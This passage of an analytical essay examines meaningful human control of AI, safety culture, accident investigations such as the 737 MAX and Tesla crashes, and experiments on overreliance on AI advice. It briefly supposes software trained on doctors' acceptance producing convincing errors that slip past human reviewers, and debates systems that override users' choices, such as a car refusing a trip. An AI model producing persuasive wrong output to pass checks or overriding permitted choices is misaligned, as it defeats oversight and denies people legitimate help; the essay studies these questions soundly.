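The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons matter, which could be the operator's, the designer's or the legislature's. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange reasons on a scale by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. A driver's intention to steer right is "proximal", her plan to get home safely is more "distal", and traffic laws and social norms are more distal still.

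Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a lorry crossing the road. The car responded to the driver's proximal reasons, because it would have slowed if he had braked. But he also wanted to arrive safely, and the car was not designed to respond to that goal when he stopped paying attention. It could not detect that he was unready to intervene, so it did not slow down and pull over. They call this a control gap. A driver can therefore have a working brake and steering wheel but lack meaningful control.

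They also suggest a simple rule for conflicts, as Kozlovski (2025) recounts in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. The system should act on a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one. By this rule, a guardrail that blocks a dangerous prescription could increase the doctor's meaningful control, because her order conflicts with her own aim of helping the patient. However, the rule gives a great deal of power to whatever part of the system determines whether reasons conflict.

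Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that systems must track normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of an action, and not just motivating reasons, which explain why someone acts. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. A system that tracked her motivating reasons may carry out her mistakes. Kozlovski replies that tracking normative reasons could be intrusive. A self-driving car that responded only to good reasons might refuse to take a gambling addict to a casino, and it is far from clear that a car should have that power.

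### A triage list

In a hypothetical emergency department, 60 people are waiting. Software scores each patient's urgency from the symptoms, age, pulse and blood pressure that a nurse recorded on arrival, then ranks the patients by score. A doctor, whose screen shows the first ten names, decides whom to see next and can ignore the order. The software is a tool, and the main reason it should track, or respond to, is that the patients who would suffer most from waiting should go first.

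Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turn tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can work on. Applied to the triage software, they might look like this:

| Property | What it could require here |
|---|---|
| An explicit moral domain, within which the system can and ought to operate | The hospital states which patients the software may rank and which reasons must count |
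| Compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits | The doctor and the software use "urgent" in the same sense |
| Ability and authority that match responsibility | The doctor answers only for patients she has the time and information to assess |
| Explicit links between the system's actions and human decisions | A record shows who chose the training data and who limited the screen to ten names |

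Suppose a man arrives with stomach pain and a normal pulse, and the software ranks him 40th. An hour later his blood pressure falls. If the software calculates scores only on arrival, he stays 40th, although his need has changed. The hospital can fix this by having nurses repeat the measurements and enter the results.

A new infection would be harder to deal with. If a mild fever now often comes before a collapse, the software may record every temperature correctly and still give fever too little weight. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend methods for detecting "concept drift", a change over time in how the data relate to the outcome the system is meant to predict. But the hospital can't measure the change until it has seen some patients collapse or heard about cases elsewhere.

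The ten-name screen creates a different problem. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority, and that her authority should not exceed her ability. Their example is a manager who has the final say over hiring but merely signs off on an AI system's recommendations. The triage doctor may be far more conscientious than this manager, but she can exercise judgement only about the ten patients she sees, even though she has authority over all 60.

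Finally, suppose the developers had no record of how urgently past patients had needed care, but did know how much the hospital had spent on each one. They therefore trained the software to predict cost as a proxy for urgency. Serious illness is usually expensive to treat, but cost also depends on how much care people received. If patients from poor districts had received fewer tests and treatments than others with the same illnesses, the software would learn to rank such patients lower.

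Past cost plays the same part here as snow did in the wolf photographs. The software may predict other patients' costs very well when the developers test it, but it fails Nozick's test. Of two equally ill patients, it will give a lower rank to the one who resembles past patients whose care cost less. The doctor assumes the order reflects need, so she takes "urgent" to mean something other than what the software measures.

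It would be unfair to hold the doctor responsible for this if she had no way of knowing. Kozlovski discusses a similar case, in which a manager called Herbert rejects a job applicant on the advice of an accredited system that is biased against Black women, though he reasonably believes it to be unbiased. The philosopher Kevin Baum and colleagues, who devised this version of the case, argue that Herbert is not directly to blame for the discrimination because he did not know enough to recognise it. Responsibility in the hospital case is easier to trace to whoever chose cost as the training target, provided they understood what it might do to the ranking.

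### The argument that tracking presupposes alignment

A system that satisfies the tracking condition responds to the right reasons, even in situations nobody has tested. Alignment requires almost the same thing. Kozlovski writes that tracking can be understood as a form of the alignment problem, which is solved when a system can identify, weigh and respond to the relevant reasons.

This is a problem for anyone who offers human control as an alternative to alignment. The triage doctor can reject any recommendation, but if the system ranks patients by cost, her authority does not make the ranking track need. If meaningful control requires tracking, and tracking requires alignment, then her control depends on alignment, which it was supposed to replace. The words "demonstrably and verifiably" make the requirement stricter, because somebody must also be able to show that the system tracks the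 right reasons, and for a trained model, good results on past patients would not be enough to show this.

One reply is that the condition applies to the whole human-machine system, which for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven includes the human operators and their interfaces as well as the machine. They give the example of a fuel gauge that always shows 10 per cent more fuel than there is. The gauge still tracks the fuel for a crew who know about the error, because they can allow for it, but not for a new crew who have not been told. They also suggest that a self-driving car unable to cope with cyclists could remain under meaningful control if it had a separate lane.

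A hospital could use the same approach by having a nurse walk through the waiting room every 20 minutes and send anyone who looked worse to the front. The department as a whole might then track need, even though the software tracked cost. On this view, meaningful control requires an aligned department but not an aligned model, which fits Shneiderman's belief that safety depends on organisations.

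Mecacci and Santoni de Sio seem less forgiving of unreliable parts. They write that each element of a system should be "maximally responsive to reasons". Taken literally, this means the hospital ought to improve the software however good its nurses are. But they also treat tracking as a matter of degree. A poor component would then reduce meaningful control without necessarily destroying it, so the reply still holds.

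A more serious weakness is that people can correct a faulty part only if they have information that the part has not already filtered. The experienced crew knew about the gauge's error, and the error was constant. The triage doctor has neither advantage. Suppose the software has ranked five seriously ill patients too low, with one in eighth place and the other four below tenth. Even if she never misjudged a patient in front of her, she would find only one of the five, and nothing on her screen would suggest that the others existed.

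Writers on meaningful control recognise this danger. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* notes that operators often have to decide with incomplete information, and that the way a system presents information can bias them. Veluwenkamp says that a person who lacks the information to assess a recommendation may not know when to intervene. The original account also requires the system to keep the operator's beliefs in line with the facts. The triage doctor is in the same position as the tennis fan, because she believes that the most urgent patients are on her screen and would believe this no matter whom the software had left out.

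The hospital could show her all 60 names, but she may not have time to read them. It could instead ask a nurse to examine five of the 50 hidden patients, chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one of the four who are seriously ill is about 35 per cent. If the same thing happened every night, that chance would rise to about 99 per cent over ten nights, and the hospital would have reason to suspect the software. Random checks are therefore better at detecting repeated errors than at protecting the first patients affected.

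This reply does not depend on how capable the software is. A paper list in order of arrival could also hide sick patients if the doctor read only the first page. Capability still matters, because it affects whether anyone can check the ranking independently. A nurse can recognise falling blood pressure without the software's help. But suppose a more advanced tool predicts heart failure 12 hours ahead from patterns that no person can perceive. A nurse who examines a low-ranked patient and finds nothing wrong has then learned little about whether the ranking is right.

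The hospital could compare the predictions with what later happens to patients, but the ranking may affect this evidence. If low-ranked patients get fewer tests, doctors will diagnose fewer illnesses among them, and the records will seem to confirm that they were healthy. To avoid this, the hospital would have to test some low-ranked patients and follow them up.

The claim that tracking presupposes an aligned model is therefore too strong for simple tools in organisations that have independent ways to find errors. It becomes more convincing as a tool's judgements go beyond what the people around it can check, especially if the tool also decides which cases they look at. In both cases, people must also act on the errors they notice, and the experimental evidence on whether they do is mixed.

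### A vague concept, or one with another purpose

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge critics who say that meaningful human control is ill-defined, does not account for the context in which systems operate, and gives designers too little concrete guidance. Kozlovski, citing Davidovic, Ekelhof and Robbins, describes the concept as still relatively vague and contested in law.

The triage case partly supports this. Two hospitals could agree on every fact about the software and still disagree about whether it tracks the right reasons, because one wants to save as many lives as possible and the other gives more weight to relieving pain. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that such disagreements will arise, since somebody has to decide which moral reasons are relevant. This is reasonable, but it means a supplier that claims "meaningful human control" has said very little until it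 names those reasons.

Kozlovski adds that even an agreed set of reasons may not settle which option to choose. He calls this underdetermination, where neither option is better and the two are not equally good either. In the waiting room, an example might be the choice between a child in severe pain but no danger and an older man with a slight risk of a stroke. A ranked list must put one of them first, and the doctor may take an arbitrary order for a medical judgement. One of his suggestions is to design systems that detect such cases and refer them to a person. The triage software could show the two patients side by side, with a note that it has no basis for choosing between them. He recognises that if such cases were common, a system that withheld its recommendation in all of them would be of little use.

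Recent studies have tried to make the concept measurable, mostly for cars. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, gives the example of a driver who wants to change lanes smoothly. The car tracks this reason if the driver considers the lane change smooth. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines data on drivers' behaviour with questionnaires about their experience of control. These methods suit driving better than triage, because a driver can feel a jerky lane change, but a doctor cannot sense that a patient is missing from her screen and might report excellent control on a night when the software hid four people from her.

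*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) is closer to the triage case because it adapts both conditions to models that inform scientists. Its tracing condition requires someone who can understand a model's behaviour by the standards of the scientific discipline. For the triage software, that would be a clinician who could explain the rankings in medical terms. A clinician who tried to explain cost-based rankings this way might well discover what was wrong.

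Meaningful human control may also be the wrong concept for a debate about safety. Veluwenkamp defines it as the kind of control that makes a person morally responsible for what a system does, but responsibility and safety don't always go together. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful control of it. Conversely, a dependable old pump might never hurt anyone, yet it would fail the tracing condition if nobody in the hospital or at its manufacturer still understood it.

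Tracking may not even be enough to identify who is responsible. Many consequentialists hold that whatever makes the world better is a reason for anyone to act. Veluwenkamp points out that if all reasons are like this, a system's tracking them does not show who controls it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) raises the same difficulty for the oversight of AI agents. The hospital's software could respond perfectly to patients' needs, but those needs are a reason for the doctor, the manager and the developer alike, so the hospital would still have to decide which of them is responsible for it.

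Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that tracing is meant to ensure that there are always people able and motivated to prevent harm, not just someone to blame after an accident. If they are right, a department that makes a named doctor responsible for the triage list, and gives her the means to check it, should miss fewer sick patients than one that does not. This is a prediction about how organisations behave, so a definition of control cannot establish it.

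## Accident records, safety culture and outside oversight

Shneiderman expects AI to become safer as the people who build, buy and inspect it adopt habits from other dangerous industries, above all civil aviation. This is a broader version of a prediction that hospital records could test, namely that a department misses fewer sick patients once a named doctor is responsible for the triage list. Much of his evidence consists of accidents.

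### Fifteen recommendations in three layers

Shneiderman (2020), in *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI*, gives five recommendations for each of the three layers in his theory of safety:

| Who acts | Aim | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| The software team | Reliable systems | Audit trails and analysis tools; software engineering workflows; verification and validation testing; bias testing; explainable user interfaces |
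| The organisation | A safety culture | Leaders committed to safety; hiring and training for safety; extensive reports of failures and near misses; internal review boards; alignment with industry standards |
| The industry | Trustworthy certification | Government regulation; external audits by accounting firms; insurers that compensate for failures; civil society organisations; professional bodies and research institutes |

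A software audit trail, like a plane's flight recorder, keeps a record that investigators can study after a failure. Organisations can also learn from near misses, which are mistakes that someone catches before they do harm. Shneiderman's list includes insurers because they pay for failures and so have a reason to demand precautions. Shneiderman also lists government regulation as a form of independent oversight, whereas Xu presents it as a fourth layer.

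Some layers would be more useful than others against the prescribing software that recommends too much of a drug for frail patients. Bias testing compares how well software performs for different groups, but the developers' records contained no frail patients. A nurse who questioned a dose and filed a near-miss report might give the hospital its first clue. An outside auditor with data from many hospitals could then check whether the same error was happening elsewhere.

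Shneiderman acknowledges that each of his fifteen recommendations still needs research to validate it. According to Research Features, he recognises that a team can test each component carefully and still not know enough about the whole system. A self-driving car or an electronic healthcare system also depends on suppliers whose products may change daily. It is unlikely that any industry could adopt all fifteen, and Shneiderman expects the changes to take decades.

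### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off the coast of Java, killing all 189 people on board. The following March another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157, Malaysiakini reported. The planes had software called MCAS that could push the nose down without instruction from the pilots. Shneiderman blames excessive automation. He writes that the designers believed MCAS could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots were not trained to override it.

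The official account of the first crash is the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT). It lists nine main contributing factors, according to the aviation news service AIN (2019). MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When this sensor gave a false reading, the software sent the plane into a steep dive. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that a repair company in Florida had miscalibrated the sensor.

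Boeing had also assumed that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the investigators' finding that the crew did not understand what was happening or know how to resolve it.

The investigators counted a factor as contributing if, without it, the accident would have been less likely or its consequences less severe. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) calls Boeing the catalyst but adds that the disaster would not have happened without the other factors.

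The pilots might well have saved the plane if someone had taught them how to switch to manual control, which they already had the authority to do. A second sensor, which is ordinary engineering redundancy, might also have prevented the dive without any extra work for the pilots.

The case is awkward for Shneiderman's third layer, because aviation is his model of good oversight and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane. AIN reports that the investigators found the FAA's oversight insufficient, and the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the 737 MAX includes a section on the FAA's history of bias in favour of Boeing. Boeing's three-second assumption followed FAA guidance, so an inspector checking it against that guidance would have found nothing wrong. The Indonesian investigators did not publish their final report until October 2019,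 too late for its lessons to help prevent the crash in Ethiopia.

### The Patriot missiles and the Tesla crash

Shneiderman devotes only one sentence to the Patriot, an air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq War, and attributes the losses to excessive autonomy. Britain's Ministry of Defence investigated one of them, the loss of a Royal Air Force Tornado and its two crew in March 2003. It found that the Patriot had misidentified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and that the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. People were therefore involved in the decision, but they lacked a reliable second way to identify the aircraft. If it had been a real missile, waiting longer could have killed them.

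Shneiderman's other case is the Tesla that hit a lorry in Florida in May 2016 while on Autopilot. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), reconstructs the trip from the car's data. Autopilot was active for 37 of the 41 minutes, and in that time it detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed a warning seven times and sounded a chime six times. Just under two minutes before the crash, the driver set the speed to 74 miles per hour, and after that he neither braked nor steered. The system did not detect the lorry, so it did not brake or warn him either.

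The NTSB gave two probable causes: the lorry driver failed to give way, and the car driver was inattentive because he relied too heavily on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design contributed to his overreliance by letting him stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance.

Shneiderman quotes the report as warning against automating just "because we can". Those words come from a concurring statement by board member Christopher Hart, which the chairman joined, not from the board's findings. Hart complained that very few owners read the manual, where Tesla explained which roads were suitable, and like Shneiderman he objected to the name "Autopilot".

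The driver had a working brake and steering wheel, and the NTSB found that he could have seen the lorry in time to prevent the crash. The board therefore recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways of sensing whether the driver is paying attention. Tesla later reduced the time before the first warning and made its automatic steering switch off for a while after three warnings. These changes take a choice away from the driver for his own protection, much like Shneiderman's example of an ignition lock with a breath test.

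In all three cases, people had some power to intervene, but more power alone would not have prevented the deaths. The pilots needed training, the Patriot crew needed better information, and the Tesla driver needed a car that would not let him ignore the road.

### Uber's test car and IBM's cancer adviser

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe use accident investigations to criticise technical research on AI safety. They respond to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Dario Amodei and colleagues sorted possible accidents by where the technical design had gone wrong. Raji and Dobbe match three of these problems with real cases and ask what the technical descriptions left out.

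In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators had behaved and warn them if necessary, but they rarely did. According to Raji and Dobbe, the NTSB blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Researchers might describe the problem as an absent supervisor, but the case supports Shneiderman's emphasis on management, since Uber already had the equipment it needed to supervise its operators.

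Another case is more relevant to supertools because it involves a system that only gave advice. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a tool that used IBM's Watson to recommend cancer treatments. Health privacy laws prevented access to patient records, so Watson's recommendations were based on official guidelines and journal articles. Then a drug for tumours with a certain genetic mutation was approved on results from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Experts revised the lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions.

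An internal investigation found that Watson fell short of the standard medicine requires, and no doctor was confident enough to use it on a patient before the programme closed. Internal review and the doctors' caution worked in this case, but they might not have if Watson's advice had been wrong for only a few patients and had looked right to the experts reviewing it.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that reports on such cases rarely blame a technical malfunction, and instead describe poor interactions between a system, its users and other people. The cases support a weaker conclusion, because Tesla's system failed to detect a lorry and Uber's failed to identify a pedestrian. Either better management or better perception could have prevented both deaths. Raji and Dobbe argue more convincingly that a precaution that works technically, such as a brake pedal or a review system for managers, is useless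 if nobody uses it.

### Whether safety culture lowers harm

Accidents can suggest that a poor safety culture is dangerous, but researchers have to compare organisations, or follow one as it changes, to find out whether a better culture saves lives. Shneiderman cites a 2016 study by Berry and colleagues in the *Journal of Patient Safety*, which found that improvements in safety culture and teamwork across a hospital system were associated with decreases in patient harm and deaths.

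This is encouraging, particularly the result for deaths, which are hard for a hospital to overlook. But an association in one hospital system does not establish that culture caused the improvement. Managers who start to take safety seriously may also hire more nurses or buy better monitors in the same years, and staff may rate the safety culture more highly because fewer patients are dying. A stronger test would introduce the same training to wards in a random order and compare the results.

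Counts of harm can also mislead. *Our patients deserve better safety reporting. AI could be the answer*, an opinion piece in Fierce Healthcare, cites a US Inspector General's finding that hospitals miss about half of the events that harm patients. A hospital that harmed 100 patients a year, and whose staff reported half of the cases, would record 50. If a better safety culture then reduced the harm to 80 patients and encouraged staff to report three-quarters of the cases, the hospital would record 60 and appear less safe, even though it had harmed fewer patients.

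According to the same piece, hospitals have made great progress in reducing infections, falls and medication errors. Nurses and doctors know these dangers well and can usually recognise them. It is less clear how far this success would carry over to an AI model whose mistakes might not resemble these familiar dangers.

### Three checks on 1,000 recommendations

Alignment researchers can accept all this evidence and still object that it concerns a particular kind of failure. Audits, incident reports and insurance work best when failures are independent, so that each check has a fair chance of catching what the previous one missed. They also work best when similar failures are common enough to study and the first one doesn't do too much damage.

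An invented example shows how much the first condition matters. The prescribing software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are bad. A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse check them in turn, and each catches 60 per cent of the bad ones that reach them. About 1.3 bad recommendations get through (20 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

Now suppose that five of the 20 look convincing, perhaps because the software gives a plausible medical reason for them, and each check catches only 10 per cent of those. About 3.6 of the five get through all three checks (5 × 0.9³), along with about one of the other 15 (15 × 0.4³). The total is about 4.6, more than three times as many as before.

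Part of this increase comes from weaker checks. A check that catches 60 per cent of 15 recommendations and 10 per cent of the other five catches 47.5 per cent of the 20. Three independent checks of that strength would miss 2.9. The other 1.7 of the 4.6 that get through do so because the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse tend to miss the same ones. A fourth check with the same weakness would reduce the total only to 3.7.

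Boeing and the FAA shared this kind of weakness when both expected pilots to react within three seconds. With AI, training could make the problem worse. If developers reward the prescribing software when doctors accept its recommendations, a growing share of its errors could be convincing ones, and reviewers could report fewer problems over time.

The second condition is a particular problem for insurers, who usually estimate risk from past claims and have none for a type of failure that has never happened. Even when a failure can be studied, it may happen again before investigators finish, as happened with the 737 MAX.

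### Replies from the study of past disasters

The most direct solution is to use checks with different weaknesses. Suppose the hospital replaces the nurse's check with a blood test after a small first dose. The test result does not depend on how persuasive the recommendation was, so the test might catch 60 per cent of both kinds of error. The number of bad recommendations that get through would then fall from 4.6 to about 2.6. The test is a better use of the hospital's money than a fourth person reading the same screen.

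People can also differ in how they check. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from earlier disasters, recommends that organisations reward "curmudgeons", whom it describes as pathologically critical thinkers. It also recommends senior safety staff and honest self-criticism after near misses. A pharmacist who distrusts every smooth explanation might catch more than 10 per cent of the convincing errors, but she would probably also delay some good prescriptions. According to the paper, such measures improve safety but never "solve" it.

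System safety, a branch of engineering that treats accidents as failures of a whole system and its organisation, offers a deeper reply. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) introduces the work of Nancy Leveson, one of the field's pioneers, to people who work on AI. It counts the people and institutions around the software as part of an AI system. Leveson argues that accidents can happen even if every component works as its designers intended, because danger also comes from how the components interact. In the triage department, for example, the software may predict cost accurately and the doctor may judge every patient on her screen correctly, yet the sickest person in the room may still wait for hours.

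From this point of view, engineers should decide what the whole system must never do and build in limits that prevent it, rather than multiply the success rates of separate checks, which was never a good way to estimate safety. The hospital could require everyone over 80 to start on half the usual dose of a risky drug, whatever the software recommends. This rule would protect many frail patients even if nobody ever discovered the model's mistake, but somebody would have to know about the danger to write the rule.

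In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) makes a similar case against an earlier edition of the International AI Safety Report. But system safety and alignment research are less opposed than his title suggests, because the model is part of the system. An engineer who wants to know how the system could fail has good reason to find out what the model computes.

Organisations can also pool what they know. If 500 hospitals use the same software and each sees one convincing but harmful recommendation a year, no single hospital has much evidence, but a national register would receive up to 500 reports. Shneiderman's third layer helps here because an outside body can see a pattern across organisations that compete or rarely talk to each other. If hospitals recognise only half of the harm, the register still gets about 250 reports, but it may get almost none if the harm is hard to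 distinguish from the illness itself.

Safety managers also try to anticipate failures that have no precedent. At a 2024 workshop that Shneiderman helped to plan, described in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Tara Behrend of Michigan State University presented risk management as imagining possible futures. Alignment researchers do this too when they invent scenarios like the fusion generator. Raji and Dobbe would add that researchers must validate imagined problems against real cases. By that standard, the five convincing errors and the 10 per cent catch rate need evidence, which experiments on people and models can provide better than accident reports.

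Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a more general defence of ordinary safety methods in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, partly because organisations want evidence that it is reliable before they use it where mistakes could do serious harm. They argue that a system that interpreted its instructions disastrously would already have failed at many less important jobs, so nobody would give it a more important one. They treat deception by AI models as an important but ordinary engineering problem.

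This is a good reason not to worry much about crude errors, but it is less reassuring about convincing ones, because the people who recorded the model's success at smaller jobs would have missed those too. The argument also depends on organisations waiting for the evidence and acting on it. M. D. Anderson's doctors did this with Watson, but Uber put test cars on public roads and failed to supervise the operators who were supposed to monitor them.

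### Who can inspect an AI developer

Outside oversight works only if outsiders can get the evidence they need. After the 2016 crash, the NTSB had to rely on Tesla to retrieve and interpret much of the car's data because no commercial tool could. The board concluded that outsiders could not analyse or verify how an automated system had performed in a crash without the manufacturer's help. It recommended a standard set of data that investigators could retrieve from any automated car.

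The NTSB also has unusual legal advantages. Congress requires it to investigate accidents and establish their probable causes, but the agency does not assign blame, and US law bars its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A company therefore has less reason to be defensive with the NTSB than with an auditor whose report might be used in court.

The main laws on the most powerful AI models do not go as far as Shneiderman, who recommends external audits. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents and to evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, but it generally allows them to do the evaluation themselves. The European Commission can carry out its own evaluation and appoint independent experts for it. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to bring in outside evaluators, with some exceptions. California's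 SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators.

An auditor with a copy of such a framework can check whether the developer ran the tests it promised. To judge whether those tests would have caught a convincing error, the auditor would need access to the model and enough time to try to make it produce one.

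## Experiments on people who use AI advice and explanations

The case for supertools assumes that someone who keeps the final decision will catch many of the tool's errors. For example, auditors can examine prescribing software before a hospital uses it, and investigators can study it after an accident, but while the software is in use, the main safeguard is the doctor who reads its recommendations. Researchers can test the assumption by giving people advice that the researchers know is wrong. They call accepting such advice overreliance.

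### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people, AI, and people working with AI did the same task. Most of the AI was older than today's chatbots. In more than 95 per cent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as the user of a supertool would.

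Hedges' g divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). If individual scores typically vary by ten points around the average, a g of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In one set of experiments, people looked for fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. When people classified pictures of birds with an equally accurate AI, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with its help. Vaccaro and her colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing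 when to overrule the AI. If so, a user's veto is least reliable when the tool is much better than its user, which is also when people have most reason to want the tool.

The same researchers have since reviewed studies of generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The exact figures are provisional because AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI working alone. Still, the two reviews reached the same overall result from almost entirely different studies and different kinds of AI.

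The encouraging result with the birds may not hold for newer systems. In the 2026 review, people with AI did much better than people alone when the AI was better at the task, but not when the people were better. Results also varied so much between experiments that neither average can be used to predict the outcome in a particular hospital.

Both reviews are evidence against the claim that a tool is always safer than an agent of equal capability, because on many tasks the AI made fewer mistakes when nobody could overrule it. However, they measure average performance, in which a trivial mistake usually counts as much as a terrible one. If a doctor slightly worsens ten of the software's good prescriptions but stops a lethal one, the prescriptions become less accurate on average even though the doctor has saved a life. The averages do not show whether people were better at stopping the worst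 errors than ordinary ones.

Giving people and AI separate parts of a task might work better than giving people a veto. Only three experiments in the 2024 review divided the work this way, and their average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The 2026 review found that combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, as the patient, the pump and the clinicians do in Shneiderman's pain relief example. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments could explain the difference.

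### When the advice is wrong

A person's average score can rise even while they become much worse at noticing errors. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) showed this with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. The researchers simulated the AI, scripting it to identify the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time, so that they could decide when it would be wrong.

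People chose the right ingredient to remove 42 per cent of the time without AI, and 56 per cent of the time with the AI's suggestion and an explanation. But on the questions where the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion and explanation were right only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for people who answered the same questions without AI.

The researchers also tried three designs meant to make people think before accepting a suggestion. In one, participants answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they had to click a button to see it. With these designs, people were right 27 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, up from 8 per cent but still far below the 49 per cent that people managed by themselves. No design was significantly better than the other two.

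Across all questions, people using the think-first designs scored 57 per cent, about the same as those given plain explanations. They caught more of the AI's errors, so they must also have rejected more of its good advice. Judging from the averages, their accuracy was roughly five percentage points lower when the AI was right and 19 points higher when it was wrong.

A hospital would have to decide whether that exchange was worthwhile. If its software made 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, the exchange would prevent about four bad prescriptions and spoil about 49 good ones. The hospital should accept this only if a bad prescription that gets through is at least 13 times as harmful as a good one that a doctor spoils, which might be true of a drug that can kill a frail patient. The numbers for doctors could be very different from those for people looking at photographs of meals. But a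 hospital that buys more accurate software will always face a version of this problem, because there are fewer errors to catch and more good advice to reject by mistake.

The think-first designs also helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants how much they enjoyed demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, only those who enjoyed such work more did significantly better with these designs on the full task, which included choosing the replacement.

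Participants who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. This should concern a field that often asks people whether they are satisfied with a product. If a hospital let its doctors vote on two versions of its prescribing software, they could well choose the one that let more errors through.

### Whether explanations help people reject bad advice

Many researchers hoped that showing users explanations would solve the problem. A doctor who can read why the software recommends a dose should be able to spot a bad reason. Several early experiments seemed to confirm this, because people were more accurate when the AI's advice came with an explanation.

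Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a flaw in that evidence. In the earlier studies they examined, the AI was much more accurate than the people, so an explanation could raise people's scores by making them agree with the AI more often, without helping them to recognise errors. In one study of nutrition, for example, people scored 46 per cent alone, the AI scored 75 and the two together scored 74.

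Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online and kept about 100 in each version of the experiment. Some judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, and others answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, tiny by current standards. Everyone who got help saw the AI's answer and its confidence level, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or sentences that counted most towards the answer.

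People who saw only the AI's answer and confidence score beat both the AI and unaided people on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, the AI scored 84 per cent, unaided people 82 and people with the AI's help 89. This is some of the best evidence for the human-centred idea that people and tools can correct each other's mistakes. But adding explanations did not measurably improve scores, and people who also saw an explanation for the AI's answer to the beer reviews scored 88 per cent.

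This small overall effect combined two larger, opposite ones. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The logic questions are especially relevant to alignment researchers' worries. No program could generate good explanations for them, so one of the study's researchers wrote a short supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones. When the AI chose a wrong answer, participants therefore read an argument a person had written to make it sound right.

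The opposite happened with book reviews. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation were about five per cent more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the AI's mistakes on this task obvious and learned to rely on it less. Participants could learn this within minutes because they found out after every answer whether they were right, whereas doctors seldom get such quick feedback on a dose.

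Both of Vaccaro's reviews fit this account. In the 2024 review, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 review, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but this could be simply because they agreed more often with systems that were usually right. Neither average measures how often people accepted wrong answers.

### Answers that participants cannot check

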